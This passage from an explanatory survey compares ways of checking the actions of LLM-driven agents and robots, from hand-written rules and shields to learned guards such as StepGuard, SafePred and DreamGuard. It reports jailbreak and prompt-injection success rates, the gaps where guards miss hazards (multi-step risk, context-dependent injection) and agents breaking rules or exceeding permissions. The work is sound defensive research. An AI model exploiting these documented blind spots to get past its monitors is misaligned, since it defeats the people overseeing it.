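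The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task and GPT-4 as the planner. In the tasks that involved handling objects, the results were:

| Method | Tasks completed | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 94% | 30% |
| Expert-written rules in the agent's prompt | 96% | 62% |
| Automaton, unchecked translations | 88% | 94% |
| Automaton, translations checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

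The 100% result was nearly guaranteed, because the same formulas defined and blocked violations, and the simulator supplied every object's true state. The figures for unchecked translations are more informative, since they show what happens when the formal rule doesn't match what the person meant. The planner is a 2023 model, and a current one might follow rules in its prompt more reliably.

Someone still has to write a rule for each hazard, and a robot may enter rooms its designer has never seen. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with RoboGuard. The designer writes a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. A language model then reads the robot's current map and turns these rules into LTL constraints on specific places and objects. This model never receives the user's instructions,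 so a malicious user has a harder time influencing it. If the robot's plan violates the constraints, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies them.

The main tests used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The strongest standard attack got the unprotected robot to accept harmful plans 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all ten types of safe task, but these involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they were unlikely to trigger false alarms.

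Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its constraints, but not that the constraints are right. Some failures occurred because the language model didn't identify a hazard, such as a hammer that someone could use as a weapon. A seriously wrong map would also lead to wrong constraints. General rules can cover more situations than specific ones, but in RoboGuard this coverage depends on how well a language model applies them.

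### Rules that run alongside the agent

*Runtime rule languages* let a designer specify how to respond to events while the agent is working, and under what conditions. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement step. For example, a financial transaction could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, asks the user to confirm. The enforcement step can also have the agent re-examine its proposed action. The language covers coding agents, household robots and automated driving.

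The branch-cleaning rule fits this form. The trigger would be a Git command, the predicate would check whether it deletes any server branch the user had not named, and the enforcement step would ask the user which branches they meant. This is more precise than blocking every deletion, but someone has to write software that can identify the branches a command will delete and the ones the user named. Identifying the branches to be deleted is fairly easy if the software lists them before the command runs, but identifying the ones the user named requires interpreting the user's words.

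### What a shield guarantees

An action can follow every rule now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A *shield* prevents this by computing in advance which actions always leave a safe way to continue.

Suppose a car can change its speed by one unit at each step, and then moves that many squares. It is travelling at speed 3, with five free squares before a wall. If it keeps its speed, it moves three squares and has two left. A check that looks one step ahead would allow this, because the car hasn't hit anything. But even if the car then brakes to speed 2, it uses the last two squares, and it hits the wall on the next step even at speed 1. If it brakes immediately, it moves two squares, then one, and stops with two to spare, so a shield allows only braking.

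To compute a shield, the software starts with the set W of all states that do not violate the rules. For each state and action, a model lists every state that could follow. The software removes a state from W if every action available there might lead outside W, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows an action only if every state that could follow is in W.

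If the system starts in W and every action goes through the shield, the system is guaranteed never to violate the specified rules, however badly the planner chooses. It also always has at least one permitted action, because any state without one would have been removed from W. The guarantee covers only rules about what must never happen, so the agent may still fail to finish its task.

A shield that blocks actions using hand-written rules can guarantee safety only if the rules describe the actual hazard, the software identifies the current state correctly, and the model includes everything that could happen after each action. If the model assumes that braking always slows the car, the shield could allow a move that ends in a collision on an icy road. But if the designer adds "the brakes may fail at any step" to the model, there is no guarantee that a moving car can stop, so the shield won't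 let the car set off.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield works regardless of how the agent learns, and the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

When no action is completely safe, a shield can limit the probability of harm instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent crossing slippery ground near lava. The software automatically builds a model from the simulated environment, calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in, and computes the shield once, before training. The researchers compared shields with different risk thresholds. Neither a real kitchen nor a programmer's computer comes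 with a complete description that software can convert in this way. On the computer, one command can run a script that changes almost anything.

### Which written rules can software enforce?

Developers write many rules for coding agents, often in CLAUDE.md, a plain-text file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. These rules are instructions to the model, and nothing else enforces them unless the developer also sets up a control. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the security rules in 481 public files matched a control built into Claude Code. These controls include sandbox settings and permission rules, which block a command or ask the user first.

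Software extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model classified 870 as security rules and judged that 144 of those (16.6%) had a matching control. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 passages and resolved their disagreements. Under their strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including any conditions, without blocking many safe actions. By that standard, an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under one practitioner's looser standard, the figure was 14.3%.

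The 16.6% figure is too high because the model often counted a partial match as a full one. If a control could block the command named in a rule, the model tended to accept it even when the rule allowed that command in some circumstances. Its instructions also told it to count uncertain cases as matches. Only about 35% of the matches it reported met the strict standard. The rejected rules fell into four groups:

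| What the rule depends on | Example | Why a built-in control doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | A block or a prompt would apply every time |
| Content | Never commit secrets | Permission rules don't inspect what is in a file |
| Meaning or system state | The backend may read a certain value but never write it | A rule about file paths can't tell reading the value from writing it |
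| Flow of data | Only calls to a language model's interface may leave the network | A list of allowed websites doesn't show what the traffic is for |

"Do not run `rails credentials`" did have a match, because a permission rule can block that exact command.

The 4.4% figure covers only one product's ready-made controls, so it isn't a limit on hand-written rules in general. For instance, a developer could add a program that scans each commit for passwords. A program that detects when a release is under way would be harder to write, and one that checks whether the user has approved it would be harder still. The study also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, mostly because they didn't use the expected words or were spread over several lines.

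Rules that the software doesn't enforce may still influence the agent. Yan cites a 2026 review by Rashidi, which reports that removing one sentence about the permitted scope of a task raised the share of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But the developer cannot tell from the file which rules the software enforces and which it leaves to the model.

### Conflicts, upkeep and cost

Rules that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose a robot must never leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and must leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm goes off while the stove knob is stuck on, the robot can't obey both. RoboGuard and the system built by Yang and colleagues both require all their safety rules to hold at once, so neither can choose which one to break. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues solve this by ranking the rules, but the designer has to foresee the conflict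 well enough to rank them correctly. A conflict between a rule and the task is easier to handle. In three tests where the rules made the task impossible, Yang's system stopped, while agents that had only been given the rules as instructions carried on and broke them.

Rule bases also need maintenance as tools change. Adding a tool to AnovaX means editing its prompt, its allowlist and the code that runs the tool. Even listing the existing controls accurately is hard. Yan compiled a table of Claude Code's controls from its documentation, and an audit three days later found three errors. One entry described a setting as restricting folder access when it grants access to more folders. Another treated a list of allowed websites as blocking all others, which it does only if the developer also turns on a stricter setting. A developer who made that mistake would have a rule that blocked nothing.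 None of the errors changed the study's results.

Hand-written rules always give the same result for the same action in the same recorded state, and a reviewer can find the exact rule that blocked an action. They can also be fast. AnovaX took less than 0.05 seconds to check a plan and start running it, while the language model took 0.7 to 2 seconds to write the plan.

Hand-written rules work best when the designer knows the hazard in advance, software can detect it reliably, and the action is rarely worth allowing. The branch example meets only some of these conditions. A one-line rule blocking every deletion on the server would have prevented the bulk deletion, but it would also block the deletion of a branch the user had named. A team that seldom deletes branches could accept that, but a team that deletes them every day would need a check that can infer what the user meant.

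## How do models learn to recognise a hazardous action?

Developers can train a model to estimate danger from examples, or ask a general language model to judge each action, instead of writing a rule for every hazard. Either kind of model can use details that no rule mentions, such as how the user worded the request. Some systems run the model as a check while the agent works, while others use it only in training, to change which actions the agent proposes.

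### Safety critics

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A *safety critic* is a second model that learns from the same trials how likely each action is to end in failure, such as a crash. Srinivasan and colleagues proposed a critic in 2020 that scores actions by their discounted probability of failure, so failures further in the future count for less.

Let F(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. If action a in state s leads to state s′, where the agent takes action a′, the score can be written as

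Q(s, a) = E[F(s′) + (1 − F(s′)) γ Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the next state is a failure, the score is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the score of the agent's next action. After each move, training shifts Q(s, a) towards the value on the right, so the scores of actions that led to a crash gradually rise.

In the shield example, the car hits the wall on its third move if it starts braking one move too late. With γ = 0.9, keeping its speed scores 0.9² = 0.81, while braking at once scores 0. A shield calculates these scores from a complete model of the car, but a critic can learn them from recorded crashes.

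To *mask* actions, the system gives zero probability to every action whose learned hazard score exceeds a threshold, then rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if a driving agent would keep its speed with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, but only keeping its speed scores above the threshold of 0.1, masking makes it always brake. If every action exceeds the threshold, the system can take the one with the lowest score.

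Discounting can hide hazards that take many moves to cause harm. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a crash certain on the thirtieth move scores only about 0.05. The score also depends on what the agent usually does next, so a safe action can look dangerous if the agent tends to follow it with a careless one. The critic also learns from failures, which can be generated by crashing a simulated car thousands of times, but no team would let a coding agent delete its real branches that often to provide training data.

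### Asking a general model to judge

A general language model has been trained on a great deal of text about fires, passwords and deleted files, so it can classify an agent's action without examples of that agent's failures. The developer gives it the task, the current state and the candidate action, and asks for a label.

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, tested nine models on 1,000 household actions, half of them unsafe. Each action came with a written description of the surroundings, and the danger depended on that description. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is dangerous only if the burner is hot. These are the results for five of the models:

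| Model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% |

The researchers also tested whether models catch severe hazards more often than mild ones. Two language models rated 41 causes of hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the average ratings into four levels: low, moderate, high and severe. Three people compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority verdict matched this order for 93.3% of the pairs.

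Models generally detected severe hazards well, but their detection rate dropped at the level just below, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside and putting an electronic device in water. Gemini detected nearly all hazards at every level. With any of the other models as the judge, a user can't assume that the hazards it misses are minor.

The study of 23 planners described earlier left open whether a model that chooses a dangerous plan would notice the danger if asked to judge that plan. CAPSafe suggests that it often would. Qwen3-32B identified 91.8% of unsafe actions, but only about half of its own plans avoided every hazard, even with safety guidelines, examples and a chance to revise. However, the planning test was much harder, with about 12 potential hazards per scene and 22 steps per task.

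Asking a model to review its own plan raised the share of tasks completed safely from 53.5% to 63.8% for Claude-Sonnet-4.5, but lowered it from 53.1% to 48.1% for GPT-5-mini, whose revised plans reached the goal less often.

#### Unsafe or merely unrelated?

An action can be off-task without being dangerous, so *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses three labels for the actions of agents that operate a desktop computer. *Allowed* actions advance the task, *unrelated* actions neither advance it nor do harm, and *unsafe* actions risk harm beyond what the task requires. If a user asks an agent to clear their YouTube history, opening a calculator is unrelated, while erasing the whole browser history is unsafe. An unrelated action should have a low task value and a hazard score near zero, but a judge that mistakes it for an unsafe one would give it a high hazard score.

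People labelled 324 candidate actions using the instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the action, which was the same information the model judges received. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the right label 79.9% of the time, GPT 5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. GPT 5.1 recognised only 37% of the unrelated actions. Claude labelled only 48% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, although a system that also blocks actions labelled unrelated would still stop some of the rest.

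Gemini had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate 217 of the 324 actions. Another 58 came from runs in which Claude worked on tasks with a hazard built into the computer's files or settings. On those 58 actions, Gemini was right 50% of the time and GPT 5.1 was right 57% of the time. With so few examples, that difference is too small to rank them.

These harder cases seem closest to the ones a check would handle in use. The researchers ran Claude on 45 tasks of this kind, first alone and then with Gemini checking each action. Claude alone finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the check, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the system stopped the other two. The check turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that was safe without it.

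### Training a guard on labelled steps

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to judge each tool call before it runs. Recordings of real agents doing harm are rare, so the researchers generated artificial ones.

Their generator first picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model called GLM-5.1 writes a plausible task in which one chosen action is the first unsafe one, then simulates the whole run, including most of the tools' responses. The generator then returns to the moment before the unsafe action and creates two other continuations, one in which the agent refuses to continue and one in which it recognises the danger and carries on safely.

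All three versions share the same history, so the guard has to learn to tell them apart by what the agent does next. The generator also creates a separate, harmless run with the same tools to stop the guard from treating the tools themselves as a sign of danger.

GLM-5.1 labels each action as safe or unsafe and gives a reason. Software then checks the format, and GLM-5.1 scores each group of runs for realism and correct labelling. In one batch, 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed. Because the same model wrote, labelled and reviewed the runs, mistakes it makes consistently could pass the filter.

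About 63% of the collection involves *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. All eight sources of risk involve a malicious, corrupted or unreliable input, and none is an honest but vague request like "clean up old branches". Some of the generated failures, however, involve an agent exceeding its permission.

#### Balancing false alarms and misses

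The researchers used 7,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. The guard model first learned to imitate 3,000 written judgments. This left it too cautious, as it judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones.

In the second stage, it wrote eight answers to each of the other 4,000 examples. An answer earned 0.5 for the correct label and another 0.5 if it also named the correct source of risk. Training made an answer more likely if it earned more than the average of the eight, and less likely if it earned less. The researchers' method, Balance-GRPO, multiplies each of these adjustments by a weight, which in simplified form is

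w = 1 + 2g.

Here g is how far the guard's accuracy on that class of example, safe or unsafe, falls below its accuracy on the other class. If the guard is right on 75% of safe examples and 85% of unsafe ones, g is 0.1 for the safe examples, so their adjustments become 20% larger. The full method also ignores very small gaps, caps the weights and corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

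| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then standard reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Then fixed extra weight on safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% |

Compared with standard reinforcement learning, Balance-GRPO lowered the false-positive rate by 3.1 points but raised the false-negative rate by 1.9 points, so most of its effect was to replace false alarms with missed hazards.

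#### Results with a working agent

The researchers next had StepGuard check every tool call made by an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When StepGuard blocked a call, the agent received a prompt to reconsider but did not see the guard's reasons. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks test prompt injection. The AgentHarm benchmark tests openly harmful requests and also measures how many harmless tasks the agent completes. TS-Guard is an earlier guard model with 7 billion parameters.

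| | No guard | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: successful attacks | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm: harm score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

The paper's main claim is that StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% while task completion fell by 2.8 points. Those figures are averages across AgentDojo and AgentDyn and exclude AgentHarm, where completion of harmless tasks fell by 18.1 points. On AgentDojo, each check took about 0.6 seconds, and the checks took up 7% of the total running time.

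### Where StepGuard goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues examined all 575 errors that StepGuard made on five collections of recorded runs and actions. They assigned each error one main cause:

| False alarms (307) | Share | Misses (268) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | Malicious intent not recognised | 19.8% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | Misunderstood or malicious tool | 17.5% |
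| Poor work mistaken for danger | 20.8% | Breach of permission or privacy | 17.5% |
| Outside action that the user had authorised | 3.3% | Risk that builds up over several steps | 17.5% |
| Broad action that the user had authorised | 1.6% | Prompt injection that depends on context | 16.4% |
| Other | 4.9% | Harmful or false content | 6.7% |
| | | Other | 4.5% |

The harmless runs in the training data were meant to prevent the most common kind of false alarm. They improved the guard's judgments in a separate test, but evidently not enough to solve the problem. The branch example shows why these false alarms are difficult to prevent, since the safe and the hazardous deletion use the same tool and differ only in whether the user gave permission.

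The misses are spread more evenly. In one, an agent submitted work under another person's identity. StepGuard checked for prompt injection, data leaks and damage to systems in its written analysis, found none, and classified the run as safe.

The percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often StepGuard flags a harmless use of a sensitive tool. The sizes of the five collections and StepGuard's accuracy on each suggest that roughly three-quarters of the errors came from judging completed runs. A guard given only the next action could make a different mix of errors.

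### Training the signal into the agent

StepGuard and the prompted judges work at selection time. A learned signal can instead shape the agent during training and play no part afterwards.

#### From a rubric to a training cost

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, did this for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A model that reads images, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 on five questions:

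| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving towards an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is it touching one? | 5 |
| How hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |
| How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

If a frame scores 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, its weighted total is ρ = 4 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1.2 = 8.2 out of 19. To give this number a meaning, the researchers use one fact about each practice run: whether anything unsafe happened in it. They apply that label to every frame in the run and fit a curve,

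P(unsafe) = σ(aρ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The safety margin of the frame is then ℓ = −(aρ + b), which is positive when the frame is probably safe and negative when it is probably unsafe. The cost is max(0, −ℓ), so a frame with a positive margin has zero cost. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −5, the example frame has a margin of 0.9 and zero cost, while a frame with a total of 15 would have a margin of −2.5 and a cost of 2.5.

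A safety critic learns from these margins:

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(o) + γ min{ℓ(o), E[max Q(o′, a′)]}.

Here o is the current camera image, o′ is the next one, and the maximum is over the robot's possible next actions. This critic estimates the worst margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from then on, whereas Srinivasan's estimates the probability of failure. Because of the "min", a long safe stretch can't make up for an earlier collision.

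When Q is above a threshold, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, it only pushes the robot towards actions with a higher Q. In a simulated navigation test, this switch worked better than adding a penalty based on the same critic. The robot reached its goal without a violation in 54% of runs, compared with 33% with the penalty, and its average safety cost was 6.9 instead of 7.8.

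Across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA raised this success rate by an average of 13 points over SafeVLA, an earlier penalty-based method. The paper also reports a 57% lower safety cost, but averaging the five reductions calculated from its results table gives 47%, and comparing the total costs gives 55%.

The rubric is a weak guide just before contact, when it matters most. On selected frames from these moments, the scoring model ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even after the researchers had added two questions to the rubric. In two of four environments, a plain collision signal led to lower safety costs than the rubric, but the robot also completed tasks less often.

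#### Learning from paired actions

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) trains a household agent on pairs of actions proposed in the same situation, one safe and one unsafe. The agent first attempts a task in a simulator. Written safety conditions are checked before an action, to catch violations such as reaching for an electrical outlet with wet hands, and at the end of the task, to catch violations such as leaving a tap running.

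GPT-4o then writes a short correction and, where necessary, identifies the step responsible. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent proposes another action with the correction in its prompt. Finally, the researchers remove the correction from the record so the agent learns to choose the safe action without a hint.

Let h be the situation, y⁺ the safe action and y⁻ the unsafe one. Training minimises

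−log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), where r = log π(y | h) − log π_ref(y | h).

Here π is the probability the agent gives an action, π_ref is that probability before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the safe action gains probability relative to the unsafe one. These pairs isolate the one choice that caused the violation, whereas whole runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

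The researchers tested the agent, which ran on Qwen3-VL-32B, on 32 tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Same model checks each action before it runs | 60.7% | 7.1% |
| Training on safe actions alone | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| Training on pairs of whole runs | 65.6% | 0% |
| SafeBranch | 59.4% | 28.1% |

SafeBranch clearly beat the untrained agent, but it beat training on safe actions alone by only nine tasks to seven. Lee and colleagues used these 32 tasks to decide which version of each trained agent to keep, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The check in the second row used the agent's own model, so the comparison doesn't show how a specialised guard such as StepGuard would have done.

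An agent trained this way needs no extra time to check its actions. But if it still proposes something dangerous, nothing stops the action or alerts the user unless the developer adds a separate guard.

### What learned checks gain and lose compared with rules

The main advantage of learned models over hand-written rules is that they can take context into account. A programmer writing a rule about wiping burners has to specify which objects and temperatures matter, whereas the judges in CAPSafe inferred this from a description. A learned guard can also recognise some hazards nobody listed. When Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two of the eight sources of risk, it was 74.9% accurate on the other six. Training on all eight gave 76.8%, and the original model scored 49.6%.

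Training may not help an agent with hazards missing from its training pairs. When the researchers applied SafeBranch's method to SafetyALFRED, the set of kitchen hazards described earlier, it produced no pairs about spoiled food. The trained agent handled 7.9% of spoiled-food hazards correctly, the same as before training, while its score for property damage rose from 3.4% to 42.8%.

Learned checks are also harder to explain and correct than rules. StepGuard gives a reason for each verdict, but the same model produces both, and the reason may not be what led to the verdict. Developers can fix a bad rule by editing it, but they usually have to retrain a faulty guard and then test whether its other judgments have changed.

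A learned score lacks a shield's guarantee. The proof that repeated updates to ShieldVLA's critic settle on a single correct answer assumes that the critic stores an exact value for every state and action. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to a neural network that learns from limited data, so their safety claims rest on experiments.

Performance can also change in new surroundings. With unfamiliar colours and lighting, ShieldVLA's safety cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 in one navigation environment but fell from 1.44 to 0.77 in another. DeAction, a guard for computer-use agents that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a reported accuracy of 84% on the benchmark its developers published with it. On another benchmark, OSGuard, it scored 58% with the same model and labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. The two benchmarks define their labels differently, which may account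 for part of the drop.

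## Can an agent predict harm that appears only later?

Some actions look harmless when an agent proposes them but cause damage later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer-use agent setting up a Python project. The agent might get the project running by changing the version of Python that the whole computer uses. But the package manager (which installs and updates other software) and important services depend on the old version, so they would stop working, and the repair could mean reinstalling the operating system. A safer option is a virtual environment, which gives the project its own copy of Python.

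A check that uses only the current screen and the proposed command has little evidence of the later harm in this case. The user wants a working project, the command installs well-known software, and the screen doesn't show the services that need the old version. A safety critic could learn to link the upgrade to the later failure, but only from records of many computers that had broken in this way.

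### How SafePred scores a candidate action

SafePred predicts the consequences of an action and then compares them with written policies. Its world model is a language model that follows a long prompt.

Before the agent starts work, SafePred uses a language model to extract what safety documents require or prohibit and to merge duplicates. It also adds a general policy that every action must help with the user's task.

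Before each action, the world model receives the task, the policies, a text description of the screen, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and the candidate action. It then writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it could create an obstacle or cause a change that can't be undone. The model lists any policies the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts this list into a hazard score.

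SafePred filters out candidates that score above a threshold, which is 0.7 in the paper's examples, and the agent chooses among the rest. If none remain, the agent uses the world model's explanation of what would go wrong and its suggested alternatives to revise the plan, then tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. For the Python upgrade, the world model might predict that the project runs in the short term but the package manager fails in the long term. The agent could then propose a virtual environment.

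In the paper's four worked examples, every flagged action scores 0.8, whether it violates one policy or two, and every approved action scores 0. The score therefore works much like a yes-or-no label. One of the flagged actions was a repeated click on an "Edit bookmark" button, which wasted time but posed no danger. The general policy treats unproductive actions as hazards, a confusion that OSGuard's "unrelated" label was meant to avoid.

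### SafePred's results

The researchers tested SafePred on the OS-Harm and WASP benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. In OS-Harm's desktop tasks, the agent may follow an attacker's instructions or misbehave on its own. WASP places attackers' instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. A language model judged whether each run complied with the policies. HarmonyGuard, one of the baselines, checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences.

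| Guard | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but most of these tests don't involve delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks and 56 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as short-term risks. The other 44 OS-Harm tasks, which appear to be 22 tasks with a variant of each, involve risks such as insecure code or changes that make later problems harder to detect.

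Without a guard, the agent complied on 41 of those 44 tasks, so there were only three violations to prevent. SafePred and the general safety prompt each prevented all three, but with the prompt the agent completed only one task.

The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 tasks as 35%, which is its rate for all 100 tasks and can't be right, because 35% of 44 isn't a whole number. The other results imply that it completed 11, or 25%. The correction matters because the researchers also tested SafePred with parts removed:

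| Version | Complied, of 44 | Completed, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 41 | 10 |
| Full SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| Without guidance on the rejected action | 44 | 7 |
| Without revision of the plan | 41 | 9 |

Long-term prediction added one completed task and prevented three violations, which is weak evidence that it helps. The apparent gain of about 12 percentage points in task completion comes from comparing against the printed 35%. The tests also did not run long enough to show whether any delayed damage would occur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include harm that is delayed or builds up over time.

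The agent proposed only one candidate at a time, so the experiments tested whether SafePred could send an action back, not whether it could choose from several. SafePred and HarmonyGuard each roughly tripled the average running time. In a separate test on recorded WASP steps, SafePred flagged 4.5% of safe actions and labelled 90.6% of all actions correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard that made no predictions, flagged 2.5% of safe actions and labelled 89.4% of all actions correctly.

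The researchers also trained a smaller guard, SafePred-8B, on 1,575 examples that larger models had produced while working on OS-Harm. They tested it on the same benchmark, where the agent complied on 94% of tasks and completed 23%. The paper mentions setting aside a tenth of the examples for validation, but doesn't mention separate test tasks. SafePred-8B may therefore have been tested on tasks it had trained on, and its score doesn't show how well it would handle new ones.

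### Predicting without words

SafePred is slow partly because a large model has to write out its predictions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting in a compressed internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the run so far.

In one example from the DreamGuard paper, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step could be routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard updates its summary after each step. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts what the summary would be afterwards and calculates two scores from that prediction. The first estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the second whether the run is heading towards harm.

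To train the second score, the researchers marked the first hazardous step in each unsafe run and gave earlier steps a target value. For a step k steps before the hazard, the target is

e^(−(k − 1)/1.5) for k = 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for anything earlier.

The targets are therefore 1 for the last step before the hazard, 0.51 for the second-to-last, and 0.26 for the third-to-last. While the agent works, DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps, so that weak signs can add up, and combines the result with the first score. It blocks the action if the first score is above one threshold, and holds it for a cautious response if the combined score is above a second threshold. Otherwise, it lets the action pass.

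The researchers set the thresholds using safe runs. They took the highest score in each run, then chose a threshold that only a fixed share of the runs would exceed. This limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a run, however many steps it has, provided that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
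| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift runs outside the test set, and its SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs. Its false-positive rate was about three to eight times as high on the three unfamiliar benchmarks as on SafetyDrift. Each check took about 0.025 seconds.

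Prediction seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms. When DreamGuard scored the current state instead of the predicted one, it flagged 25.4% of safe runs on ASSE-Security, up from 9.8%, while the share of unsafe runs it flagged barely changed.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard raised an alert before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. That average means some alerts came at least four steps early, when the training target for the second score was zero. These alerts count as successes because the run later became unsafe, but some may have been false alarms that happened to fall in an unsafe run.

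Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on SafetyDrift. It flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones, and each check took 7.7 seconds. SafePred was designed for computer screens and relies on suitable written policies, so adapting it to these recordings may explain part of its poor performance.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard raised the safety rate on 48 unsafe cases from 18.8% to 72.9%. On 52 harmless cases, the completion rate fell from 94.2% to 90.4%, a loss of two tasks.

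### Predicting the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to agents that operate phones. The system first rejects openly harmful requests. For each action after that, a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B uses a screenshot to predict the next screen, describes it in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the action is labelled unsafe, SeerGuard ends the task. Describing the next screen takes much less computation than generating an image of it, and the description can focus on changes that matter for safety, such as a payment going through.

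The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Its safety labels were less reliable. On 102 safe and 102 unsafe recorded tasks, it flagged 79.4% of the unsafe ones and, based on its reported precision, about 40% of the safe ones.

Yu and colleagues also tested SeerGuard with working agents, and report combined scores for safety and usefulness. Solving those scores for their parts gives the following approximate rates:

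| Agent | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 37% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 46% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 69% |

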